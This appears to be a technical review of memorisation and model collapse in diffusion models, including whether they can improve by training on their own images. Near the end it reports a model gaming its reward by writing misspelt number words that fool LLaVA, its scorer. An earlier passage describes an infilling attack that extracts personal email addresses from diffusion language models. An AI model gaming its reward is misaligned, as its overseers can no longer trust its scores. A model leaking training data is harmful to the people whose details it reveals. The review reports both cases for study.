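A network large enough to memorise its training set still needs time to do so. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale images of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels, and checked 10,000 samples at each of 40 points during training. For a network with 4 million parameters, sample quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, so the delay grew in proportion to the dataset. With 1,024 training images, none of the samples were copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were by 1.62 million steps.

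Dividing 100,000 by 300 gives a lower limit of about 330 faces in this setting. A model trained on fewer faces starts copying before its samples are good, while a developer with more can stop training when the images are good and still new. Wider networks produced good samples and started copying sooner by the same factor, so the limit hardly changed between 1 and 16 million parameters.

The delay arises because the ideal denoiser has to switch abruptly between training images when there is little noise. In the black-and-white example, S has to rise by only 1 at t = 0.5 for the prediction to go from −0.76 to 0.76, compared with about 16 at t = 0.1, where there is more noise. Neural networks tend to learn gradual changes first and abrupt ones much later, and the abrupt ones take longer to learn when there are more training images.

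Marion and Wu found the same proportional delay on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 to 16,384 images and models of 3 to 201 million parameters. Larger models started copying sooner, but they produced better images before that point. Marion and Wu argue that this largely explains why big models don't copy, since they would have to train for an impractically long time first. This is partly conjecture, as they acknowledge, because nobody can train one long enough to check. The explanation is also incomplete, since Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images.

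### Is repetition to blame?

The two teams' results disagree about the role of repetition. Bonnaire and colleagues conclude that repetition alone doesn't cause copying. They mostly used batches of 512 images, so 300 steps per image comes to about 150,000 passes through any larger dataset, which looks like a fixed limit on the number of passes. But when they used the whole training set at every step, with 128 to 512 faces, larger sets still took proportionally more steps to memorise. Because each of those steps was a full pass, the number of passes before memorisation also grew with the size of the set.

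Marion and Wu's results fit the fixed limit better. With batches of 16 to 128 images, copying began after about the same number of passes whatever the batch size or dataset size. The difference between the two sets of results may come from the batch sizes or the training algorithms. Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum, while Marion and Wu used Adam, which is more common. In a test on artificial data, Bonnaire and colleagues found that models trained with Adam produced good samples, and later started copying, after far fewer steps. An ordinary model may therefore start copying before the 150,000 passes they reported. Both sets of results mean that a model large enough to memorise its dataset will eventually copy it if training continues.

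### How many images are enough?

The table puts the measured thresholds together. *Probing Cosmology* is *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), which trained on scientific images instead of photographs.

| Study | Images | Parameters | Copied when trained on | Made new images when trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadkhodaie and colleagues | Faces, 80 × 80 | 7.6 million | 1 to 100 | 100,000 |
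| Kadkhodaie and colleagues | Bedrooms, 32 × 32 | 0.7 million | – | 20,000 |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | Grey faces, 32 × 32 | 4 million | 1,024, after 1.62 million steps | 1,024, at 190,000 steps |
| Marion and Wu | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93 million | 2,048, late in training | 2,048, early in training |
| *Probing Cosmology* | Cosmology images | – | 512 (34% of samples new) | 1,024 (all samples new) |

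A small model trained on a single kind of subject needs at least roughly a thousand images to produce new samples, and more to produce good ones. Marion and Wu's model produced new pictures when trained on 2,048 images, but they were visibly worse and less varied than when it was trained on 16,384. Tens of thousands of images were enough for two separately trained networks to produce similar results. Higher resolution increases the number of images needed, but less than proportionally. In Kadkhodaie and colleagues' tests, going from 80 to 160 pixels a side added much less to that number than going from 40 to 80.

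When training time is fixed, larger models tend to copy more. In the cosmology study, a larger network with the same training budget produced only 17% new samples when trained on 512 images and 84% when trained on 1,024. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports the same tendency on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches. This is compatible with the steady limit that Bonnaire and colleagues found, because they assumed a developer would stop training each network as soon as its samples were good, and larger networks reach that point earlier.

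There is no comparable figure for large models and varied content. According to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), earlier work left open where the threshold lies for more powerful models on complex datasets. MiniDog's training set has well over a thousand images, but it covers many breeds in colour, so the minimum for grey faces is a poor guide to how many images MiniDog needs to avoid copying.

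### Copying in text models

Text diffusion models also begin to copy if they train for long enough. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes masked diffusion models trained at the character level on text8, a standard collection of English text. The measure of copying was the share of characters in a generated passage that matched the closest training passage. The training and validation losses fell together at first, and the models started reproducing training text when the two losses separated. The training time before copying began grew in proportion to the size of the training set.

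Benchmark scores can keep improving after the validation loss starts to rise, so a developer who keeps training on repeated text to raise the scores may end up with a model that recites it. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no rise in validation loss over hundreds of passes, which is indirect evidence suggesting that their models hadn't reached this stage.

When training data is repeated little, text diffusion models seem to copy it less than autoregressive models do. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each kind in the same way, then gave both a single pass through the Enron emails, a public archive of company correspondence. They prompted the models with the 100 tokens before an email address and counted the address as memorised if 10,000 attempts had at least a 50% chance of producing it exactly,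 which requires a success rate of only about one in 14,000 per attempt. Of 3,000 addresses, the autoregressive model had memorised 213 and the diffusion model 16.

The comparison favors diffusion models in two ways. A diffusion model learns less from one pass over a text, so some of the difference may reflect weaker learning. The prompts also give only the preceding text, which suits autoregressive models, while a diffusion model can use the words on both sides of a gap. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, gave diffusion models the text on both sides, as an attacker with a redacted copy of the documents could. This recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal information as prompting with the preceding text alone, and LLaDA then leaked more email addresses than an autoregressive model of similar size.

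The larger of Luo and colleagues' diffusion models also memorised more. LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, had memorised 179 of the 3,000 addresses after the same single pass. None of these experiments tested a model with billions of parameters after hundreds of passes over the same text, the situation most relevant to claims of extreme data efficiency.

### What a good score can hide

Copying distorts some scores much more than others. Reproducing the training set doesn't lower the loss on unseen text, so the validation losses that favour text diffusion are fairly safe from this problem. FID can miss copying even when it's calculated against unseen images. Marion and Wu calculated it against both training images and unseen images, and the two scores stayed almost the same even as their models went from making new pictures to making copies. The two sets of real images have nearly the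 same statistics, so copies of one also score well against the other.

A developer has to search for copies directly. Bonnaire and colleagues measured the pixel distance from each sample to its two nearest training images, and counted the sample as a copy if the nearest was less than a third as far away as the second. A sample at distances of 2 and 9, for example, counts as a copy. This test can fail if the training set contains two nearly identical pictures, because a copy of one is about equally close to both. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed such pairs before training. Comparing whole images can also miss samples assembled from pieces of different training pictures, such as the bedrooms their network generated after training on 100 pictures.

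When developers lose access to most of their training images, copying limits how much extra computation can make up for the loss. If they keep training on a small licensed collection, the model eventually reproduces it, and a larger model does so sooner. That could also be a legal problem, since some court rulings depend on whether a model reproduces protected work.

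## What goes wrong when a diffusion model trains on its own images?

When each new image model trains only on pictures that the previous model generated, the models' output becomes less realistic, less varied or both, often within five rounds. Keeping the original photographs in the training set slows the decline and, in many experiments, stops it. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, partly because they define failure differently.

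A developer short of photographs might start a self-training loop on purpose, by repeatedly generating extra pictures and training on them, or by accident, by collecting generated pictures from the web. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety over repeated rounds of training.

### Three kinds of loop

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, distinguish three loops. The first model always trains on real data, and the loops differ in what the later models get:

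- In the fully synthetic loop, they get only generated images.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, they get generated images plus the same fixed set of real ones every time.
- In the fresh data loop, they get generated images plus new real ones each round.

LightGen's training on pictures from FLUX and DALL-E 3 was not a loop, because the images passed from one model to another only once.

### A bell curve that narrows

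The simplest fully synthetic loop uses numbers instead of images. It starts with 100 samples from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and fits a new curve by calculating the samples' mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Each later round replaces the samples with 100 new ones from the latest fitted curve and fits another curve to them.

Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so the fitted variance averages 99/100 of the true variance. Each round draws its samples from the curve fitted in the previous round, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over those 100 rounds.

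Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 1, but the curve still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors tends to shrink, just as a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original amount. After 100 rounds, about half of all runs have a variance below 0.36, while a few runs with very wide curves keep the average at 1. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the variance eventually goes to zero even with the corrected formula.

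Larger samples slow this down a lot. With 10,000 samples a round and the uncorrected formula, the expected variance falls by only 1% in 100 rounds.

### Where the errors come from

Finite sampling is the only source of error in the bell-curve example. When it affects images, rare features are the most likely to be lost. If one generated face in 10,000 has an eye patch, a batch of 10,000 faces has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model trained only on that batch has no eye patches to learn from.

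Imperfect fitting is the second source. A network never matches its training data exactly, and the next network learns the first one's mistakes as if they were real features. In one training loop run by Alemohammad and colleagues, a faint cross-hatched pattern on generated faces grew stronger with every round.

The third source is biased sampling. Most image generators are set up to favour typical, good-looking pictures. Diffusion models usually do this through guidance, which pushes each denoising step further towards matching the prompt or label. People add to the bias when they keep only the best results.

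In the bell-curve example, biased sampling means drawing from a narrower curve than the fitted one. If each model's samples have only 80% of the fitted variance, the tenth model has 0.8⁹, or 13%, of the original variance, even with unlimited samples. Without this bias, ten rounds of sampling with 100 samples each leave an expected 90%.

### Faces and digits

Alemohammad and colleagues ran the fully synthetic loop on two image collections. For FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces, they used StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator that isn't a diffusion model. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they used a diffusion model based on Ho and colleagues' design. Every model trained from scratch on as many generated images as the original set had real ones.

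Precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, measures quality. Recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, measures variety. When the model trained on its own images without biased sampling, FID, precision and recall all got worse within five rounds. By the tenth round, the generated digits were illegible, and their ten separate clusters were merging into one.

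With biased sampling, the digits stayed legible and precision improved, but recall fell faster. The model ended up drawing each of the ten digits almost the same way every time. A developer who judges the pictures one at a time would miss this kind of collapse, since each looks fine.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, studied how the images lose structure. They ran a fully synthetic loop for six rounds on digits and on celebrity faces, fine-tuning a diffusion model on 1,000 images in each round. They then passed each round's images through the first model, trained on real pictures, and recorded its internal values. A clustering program sorted the images into groups.

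For real images, the groups' internal values vary in clearly different directions. Cai and colleagues' score is zero when those directions are at right angles and rises as they overlap. The score rose over the rounds, so the generated images were becoming harder to tell apart by type. This doesn't show directly that the later networks' own representations had decayed, because the first network did all the measuring. Each round also had only 1,000 images, which made finite sampling a bigger problem than it would be for a large developer.

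### Adding instead of replacing

The fully synthetic loop discards the real data after the first round, which few developers would do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two loops, one that replaces the old data each round and one that keeps it, so that every model trains on the real data and all the generated data so far.

They ran experiments first and then, to explain the results, analysed a simpler case that they could solve exactly. A linear model predicts an output from d inputs, using T examples whose outputs contain random noise of variance σ². The fitted model then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model trains on those. After n rounds, the expected error on real data is:

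replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6

Here c = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model, trained only on real data. When data accumulate, the batch from round i is 1/i of the training set at that point. Its noise therefore moves the fit 1/i as much as it would if the model trained on that batch alone, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

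A third option is to discard the real data but generate a larger batch each round, to match the size of the accumulated set. The table shows each option's approximate error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Round | Replace | Replace with ever larger batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Larger batches help, but the error still grows without limit if the real data is left out. Accumulating data across rounds keeps the error below 1.65 times its starting value, but makes the training set ten times as large by the tenth round.

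Their experiments, which used neural networks, mostly fit this pattern. Small language models trained on TinyStories got worse over five rounds when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or improved when it was added to the old. A diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules was first trained on 40,000 examples. Its loss stayed roughly constant over eight rounds when the data accumulated. When new data replaced the old, its loss rose sharply, but nearly all of the increase came in the first round of training on synthetic data.

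Images were the exception in experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who trained a variational autoencoder, a simpler kind of generator, on celebrity faces. Its error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and its faces lost details such as glasses. The title of a follow-up paper, *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse*, is therefore too strong as a general rule for images.

### Why the two sides disagree

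Alemohammad and colleagues had also tried accumulation, with both faces and digits, and concluded that it only delays the decline. The findings conflict partly because the two groups define failure differently. Alemohammad and colleagues count any growing distance from the real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that grows without limit. In the linear case, the error under accumulation rises by 55% in ten rounds and by only a few per cent more after that. If an experiment stops at round six or ten, such a curve is hard to distinguish from one that never levels off.

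A more serious difference is that the linear case leaves out biased sampling. Suppose the bell-curve loop accumulates equal, very large batches, and each new batch has 80% of the variance of everything collected so far. The tenth model then has 67% of the original variance, compared with 13% under replacement. But the hundredth has 43%, and the variance keeps falling towards zero because the real batch makes up less and less of the data.

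A constant share of real data does stop the variance from shrinking indefinitely. With the same sampling bias, it settles at 83% of its original value if half of every training set is real, and at 36% if a tenth is. So when generators favour typical images, the real data's share of the training set matters, not just whether the data is kept.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated text at a low temperature, a setting that favours likely words, and accumulation still kept the error from rising. But they tested this for only five rounds.

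The theory also depends on assumptions about the model. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that, under standard statistical conditions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs cases outside those conditions in which a model collapses arbitrarily fast even though all the original data stays in the training set.

### How much real data is enough?

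Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, give two conditions under which a loop with a fixed real dataset is stable. The first model must already be good, and there must be enough real data relative to synthetic. If s is the number of synthetic images per real image, their condition is:

s × (1 + kε) < 1/2

where ε is the distance between the real data and the best model that the network could represent, and k depends on the shape of the training objective. For a network that could represent the data perfectly, ε is zero and s must be below 1/2, so synthetic images can make up at most a third of the training set. At s = 1/4, a small initial error shrinks to about a third of its size each round. A less capable network tolerates fewer synthetic images.

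The proof that this condition is sufficient assumes unlimited samples, and the condition may not be necessary. With finite samples, the model stays near the best solution without settling exactly on it.

Bertrand and colleagues retrained a strong diffusion model 20 times in a loop, using different proportions of real images and images the model had generated. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the loop was stable even with as many synthetic images as real ones. On FFHQ, a dataset of faces, at 64 by 64 pixels, it was stable only below about one synthetic image for every two real ones. Even so, sample faces from a half-synthetic loop looked about as good as those from a model retrained on real faces. Training only on synthetic images failed on both datasets.

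These tests used milder conditions than those of Alemohammad and colleagues. Each round continued training the previous model instead of starting from scratch, and the models took no prompts or labels, so guidance couldn't bias the samples.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, derived a limit that covers more kinds of model. If every round adds a drift of at most d from the data it trained on, and a share α of every training set is the original real data, the drift after i rounds contributes an error of at most a constant times:

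d × (1 − (1 − α)^i) / α

This stays below d/α however long the loop runs. As α approaches zero, it becomes d × i, the same steady growth as in the linear case with replacement. The full result also requires that changing one real example has little effect on what the model generates many rounds later.

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses a training loop that adds fresh real data each round. Here α is now the fresh share of the training data. If the errors are small, an error made m rounds ago keeps (1 − α)^(2m) of its effect on the paper's measure of distance from the real data. The table gives example values for both formulas.

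| Real share of each training set | Limit on drift after 10 rounds (Fu and colleagues) | Limit after any number of rounds (Fu and colleagues) | What is left of an error after 10 rounds (Khelifa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 × d | 10 × d | 12% |
| 50% | 2.0 × d | 2 × d | about one millionth |
| 90% | 1.1 × d | 1.1 × d | practically nothing |

In Khelifa and colleagues' 20-round test on artificial data, the model stayed accurate with 90% fresh data, and its samples blurred somewhat with 50%. With 10%, the samples became more and more scattered, whereas in the bell-curve example they bunch together. Imperfect fitting can therefore lead a diffusion model to produce nonsense as well as samples that are too alike.

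Synthetic images can be useful when a model also trains on fresh real images. In Alemohammad and colleagues' simulations with bell curves, a modest number of synthetic samples improved the model because they carried information from real samples used to train earlier models. Beyond a threshold, synthetic samples made the model worse, and stronger sampling bias lowered that threshold.

Even when the error stays bounded, a model trained on its own images may not improve. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) notes that loops protected in this way level off no better than the first model. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising any better. The stable loops on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, because those experiments kept the real dataset the same size and tested whether the model got worse,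 not whether more data would make it better.

### Generated images on the web

Developers rarely run a fully synthetic loop. The review *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) treats it as a worst case, useful mainly for theory. A company that already holds a billion photographs can keep them, and its next crawl of the web will bring in new photographs mixed with generated pictures. This is closest to the fresh data loop, but with old data also accumulating.

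Generated images do enter training sets by accident. Alemohammad and colleagues found images from several older generators, including StyleGAN and DALL-E, in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. They showed examples but didn't estimate what share of the dataset was generated. Without that estimate, the formulas above can't show how close a developer is to trouble.

In the experiments, each model trains on images made by earlier versions of itself, whereas generated images on the web come from many models, whose flaws may partly cancel out. People also choose which images to post, which removes obvious failures and can raise quality. But their choices also favour polished, typical images, which reduces variety in a training loop.

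Access restrictions could raise the share of generated images in training data. Suppose 10% of the images in a crawl are generated, and photographers then block 80% of the real ones while the generated ones stay open. Of every 100 images, 18 real and 10 generated ones remain, so the generated share rises to 36%, slightly above the maximum of one third that Bertrand and colleagues' condition allows. A developer can lower the share by adding photographs it collected earlier, but those don't show anything that has appeared since.

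## Can a diffusion model improve by training on its own images?

A diffusion model can improve by training on its own images, but only slightly unless something else supplies new information. Some methods use the images to find and undo the model's systematic errors. In others, a person, a program or another model judges or corrects the images first. The gains have mostly levelled off within a few dozen rounds of training, and these methods do more to refine a model already trained on real images than to replace those real images.

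A diffusion model's own images contain no information about the world beyond what the model has already learned. If its training set had no lutes, training on a million of its own images won't teach it what a lute looks like. Any gain must come from making better use of what the model has learned, or from an outside signal. A plain self-training loop provides neither, so the model's errors build up.

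### Measuring an error by repeating it

The bell-curve loop shows how a model's own samples can help. Fitting a curve to 100 real samples with the uncorrected formula gives an average variance of 0.99, when the true value is 1. Someone who didn't know about this bias could discover it by drawing 100 new samples from the fitted curve and fitting again. The second variance averages 0.9801, which is 0.0099 lower than the first. The first fit probably lost about the same amount, and adding that back gives 0.99 + 0.0099 = 0.9999.

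Statisticians call this bootstrap bias correction. Running the fitting procedure again on the new samples shows how it goes wrong, but the samples add no information about the real data.

The correction works only for systematic errors. If the 100 real samples happened to have a mean of 0.1 instead of 0, new samples from the fitted curve would also centre on 0.1, and the second fit would not reveal the error. Similarly, a developer can correct a network's tendency to make hair too smooth if it recurs every time the network is trained, but cannot correct for training photographs that happened to include nobody with an eye patch.

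### Steering away from a worse copy

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* applies this idea to images with a method called SIMS:

1. Train a base model on real images.
2. Generate a set of images with it, roughly as large as the real set.
3. Copy the base model and briefly train the copy on the generated images alone. Then throw those images away.
4. To make a new image, run both networks at every step and push the base model's prediction away from the copy's.

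The combined prediction is:

prediction = base + ω × (base − copy)

where ω sets the strength of the push. If the base model predicts 0.60 for a pixel, the copy predicts 0.55 and ω is 0.9, the sampler uses 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.645. The copy has exaggerated the base model's errors, so moving in the opposite direction should reduce them.

The method lowered FID on all four datasets in the paper.

| Dataset | Real images | Generated images | FID before | FID after |
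|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1.97 | 1.41 |
| FFHQ faces, 64 × 64 | 70,000 | 100,000 | 2.39 | 1.04 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 2.56 | 1.73 |

Ordinary training on the same generated images did the reverse. On the larger ImageNet pictures, it raised FID from 2.56 to 6.07.

The paper also reports an FID of 1.33 on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. The base model for this result was trained on a mixture of real and generated images before the SIMS steps began. According to the paper, it is an open question why the mixture helped.

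SIMS doubles the computation needed to generate an image, because two networks run at every step. When generation was limited to 40 network runs per image, the smaller ImageNet model's FID was about 1.70 with or without SIMS, so SIMS helps only when more runs are allowed. Sharing half of the network between the base model and the copy reduces the computation to 1.5 times that of the base model alone, but worsens the FID from 0.92 to 1.01.

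The generated images may not be essential. AutoGuidance, which Karras and colleagues published in 2024, uses none and instead steers the model away from a smaller, less trained version of itself. With a base model of the same size, it scored 1.34 on the larger ImageNet pictures, clearly better than SIMS at 1.73. On the smaller ones it was slightly worse, at 1.01 against 0.92. Both methods need a copy of the model whose flaws are useful to steer away from, and training on generated images is one way to make one.

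### Subtracting the damage from the parameters

Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, avoid the double cost by making the correction once, in the model's parameters. They train a copy briefly on generated images, as in SIMS, and then calculate:

new parameter = original + w × (original − copy)

If training on generated images moves a parameter from 0.50 to 0.52, then with w = 1 its final value is 0.48. The result is a single network that takes no longer to run than the original.

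Because sampling is biased, training a model on its own samples changes its parameters so that it generates more typical images and fewer rare ones. Reversing that change should bring back some of the rare images. For a small correction of size w, the error on real data changes by roughly −a·w + b·w², where a and b are positive. A little correction therefore reduces the error, w = a/(2b) reduces it most, and any w above a/b makes the model worse than it was without the correction.

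The proof assumes that the model is already good and that its sampler favours typical images. For the rare sampler that favours unusual images, the theory predicts that ordinary self-training would help and Neon would do harm.

The table shows the main results. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, and the IMM model generates an image in very few steps.

| Model | Dataset | Generated images | Extra training compute | FID before | FID after |
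|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | 6,000 | 1.75% | 1.78 | 1.38 |
| Diffusion | FFHQ, 64 × 64 | 18,000 | 0.85% | 2.39 | 1.12 |
| Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 3.2% | 3.50 | 2.32 |
| IMM, 8 steps | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 30,000 | under 0.005% | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Autoregressive (xAR-L) | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 750,000 | 0.36% | 1.28 | 1.02 |

The last score was a record and is reported in the paper's abstract, but it came from an autoregressive image model. On faces, Neon scores slightly worse than SIMS (1.12 against 1.04) but uses half the computation per image. With Neon, IMM also scored better in four steps (1.69) than the original IMM did in eight.

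The improvement is mostly in variety. On CIFAR-10, precision, which measures quality, fell steadily as w increased. Recall, which measures variety, rose to a peak near the value of w that gave the best FID, then fell. A user who looks at one picture at a time might therefore notice little improvement, or even a slight loss of quality.

Two control experiments support the explanation. In the first, Alemohammad and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 copy on images from other kinds of model. The correction lowered FID from 1.97 to 1.38 with the model's own images, 1.59 with images from a flow matching model and 1.80 with images from IMM. In the second, they used real photographs that had been artificially corrupted, and FID didn't improve. So the method needs images containing the model's own mistakes, or similar ones, rather than just any corrupted images.

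Neon's correction uses only generated images, but the researchers needed real images to choose w. They tried many values and kept the one with the lowest FID, which takes real images to calculate. The same is true of ω in SIMS. A developer with no real images could still apply the correction but wouldn't know how strong to make it.

### A judge that knows more than the model

The other way to improve is to use outside information. The simplest version is a filter, in which the model generates many samples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains on the accepted samples. Each verdict provides at most one bit of information, but many verdicts together can provide much more.

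Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out what this does to a linear model in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier has its own estimate of the correct parameters, which may be wrong, and accepts a sample if it is close enough to that estimate's prediction.

Filtering reduces the random error left over from having few real examples, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's mistakes. Leaving out a small cross term, the squared error in each direction after one round is about:

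m²·e + m/n + b²

Here e is the error of the model trained on real data, m (between 0 and 1) indicates how much of the scatter the filter leaves, n is the number of accepted samples, and b reflects the verifier's bias. All errors are in units of the noise in the data.

If e = 0.01, m = 0.5 and n = 800, the new error with an unbiased verifier is 0.0025 + 0.0006, or about 0.003, which is less than a third of the original. If b is 0.1, the verifier's bias adds 0.01 and the total rises to 0.013, so the training makes the model worse.

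Over many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true value of a parameter is 0, the model starts at −3 and the verifier's estimate is 1. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model and that estimate, the model is at −0.05 after six rounds, which is almost exactly right. But the process has no signal to stop there, and after 20 rounds the model is at 0.95, still much closer to the true value than when it started but much further away than it was after round six.

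A stricter filter makes the model converge faster, but to the same result. That result is correct only if the verifier is unbiased. A mildly biased verifier brings early gains that later stall or partly reverse, and a badly biased one makes the model worse, either from the start or in the long run.

To see whether this holds for images, Yi and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which isn't a diffusion model, on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit, and the autoencoder trained on those. FID fell quickly, then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best. Without the filter, FID got much worse.

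But the best verifier had trained on all 60,000 real digits, so the generator's improvement from 500 examples drew indirectly on the other 59,500. Training a generator directly on all 60,000 worked better than using them through a verifier, with a score of 17.56. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits helped less, and the weakest made the generator worse.

### Correcting the samples with physics

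A corrector repairs samples instead of rejecting them. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, using a diffusion model that generates human movement from a written description. These models make visible physical errors, such as feet sliding along the ground or sinking through it.

In each of 50 rounds, the model generated new movements, and a body in a physics simulator tried to imitate them. The body couldn't put its foot through the floor, so its version of each movement was physically possible. The model then trained further on the real recordings and these corrected movements.

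The starting set had 2,794 real recordings in some runs and as few as 64 in others. With 64 recordings and an equal number of uncorrected movements, the model collapsed, and some of its figures moved in ways unrelated to the description. With corrected movements, it stayed stable and performed about as well as a model trained for just as long on the real recordings alone.

That comparison is discouraging for anyone hoping to use less data. The simulator supplied real knowledge about physics, but after 50 rounds the benefit of the extra movements was little more than enough to offset the harm they did. The test may have been hard on the method, since FID and the other measures compare movements with recordings and may not fully reward obeying physics.

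The theory behind the experiment extends Bertrand and colleagues' stability condition. If a correction mixes the model's distribution with the best one its network could represent, in proportions of 1 to γ, the loop is stable when:

s × (1 + kε) < (1 + γ)/(2 + γ)

As before, s is the number of synthetic examples per real one, and kε is zero for a network that could represent the data perfectly. With no correction, γ is 0 and the limit is 1/2, the original result. As γ grows, the limit approaches 1, so even perfect correction only doubles the number of synthetic examples the proof allows. Gillman and colleagues suspect the real limit is higher, and their experiments with equal numbers of real and synthetic movements are consistent with this.

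They also tried correction on handwritten digits, by replacing each generated digit with the nearest of 16 averages of real ones. The digits stayed legible for 50 rounds, but 16 averages can't represent all the variation in people's handwriting. When Cai and colleagues tested a similar correction on digits and faces, it reduced variety and raised FID.

### Preferences and rewards

For images, the judge is often a person or a reward model that predicts what people would choose. Even sensible choices can narrow what a model produces. Suppose half of the dogs a model generates are golden retrievers, and a judge accepts 60% of the retrievers and 40% of the others. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of accepted images, retrievers make up 60% of the dogs after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Yi and colleagues cite a proof by Ferbach and colleagues (2024) that repeated selection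 with a fixed reward eventually leaves only the highest-scoring images.

Self-play trains a model against an earlier version of itself. Each round makes a set of target images more likely and the earlier version's images less likely, and the improved model then replaces the earlier version for the next round. Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this method to fine-tune a text-to-image model, with images that people had preferred as the targets. By the second round, the model scored higher on measures of human preference than models trained with earlier preference methods. The targets limit how far the model can improve, because it has nothing more to learn from them once its own images are indistinguishable from them.

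The targets can also be real photographs, as in Direct Discriminative Optimization (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to tell its own earlier images from the photographs it learned from. This lowered the FID of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model from 1.79 to 1.30, slightly better than Neon, but Alemohammad and colleagues put its extra training compute at 12%, about seven times Neon's. The method adds no new photographs, so the gain comes from making better use of the old ones.

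Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of targets. The model generates several images for the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely. If four images score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the steps that led to the first image become more likely, those that led to the last become less likely, and the other two images have no effect.

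The measured gains can be large. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Liu and colleagues raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, and its accuracy at writing text inside images from 59% to 92%. Both final scores may overstate the improvement, because they came from the same kind of automatic check that supplied the reward. The model did learn to use what it already knew much more reliably, but it can't have learned to draw new objects from a program that only counts and locates them.

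The reward can rise while the images get worse. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model for drawing the right number of animals, using LLaVA to describe the images. The model began to add misspelt number words to its images, which misled LLaVA even when the number of animals was wrong. When they rewarded images that were hard to compress, the model eventually produced noise.

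This is the same failure as in the linear model, where the parameters pass the true value on their way to the verifier's estimate. Developers can stop training early or add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Both measures help, but they also limit how much the model can change.

### How many rounds help?

The longer experiments all end in a plateau or a decline.

| Experiment | Outside signal | Rounds | Result |
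|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS on a two-dimensional bell curve | None | 100 | No decline if synthetic samples are few |
| SIMS on digits and faces, repeated by Cai and colleagues | None | 5 | Unstable, then worse |
| Filtering by Cai and colleagues | Classifier trained on real images | 5 | Stable |
| Physics correction (Gillman and colleagues) | Simulator | 50 | Level with real data alone |
| Verified digits (Yi and colleagues) | Verifier trained on 60,000 digits | 40 | Early gains, then a plateau |

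The claim that SIMS can run indefinitely without decline rests on the bell-curve experiment. In each of 100 rounds, the model trained on the same 1,000 real samples plus a batch of synthetic samples from the previous model. With 125 synthetic samples per batch and the best ω, the long-run error was 0.996 times that of the first SIMS model, compared with 1.71 times under ordinary training. With 1,000 synthetic samples, the figures were 1.20 and 6.69. Even in the best case, 100 rounds reduced the error barely more than one round did, because the first correction removes most of the systematic error and leaves little for later rounds to correct.

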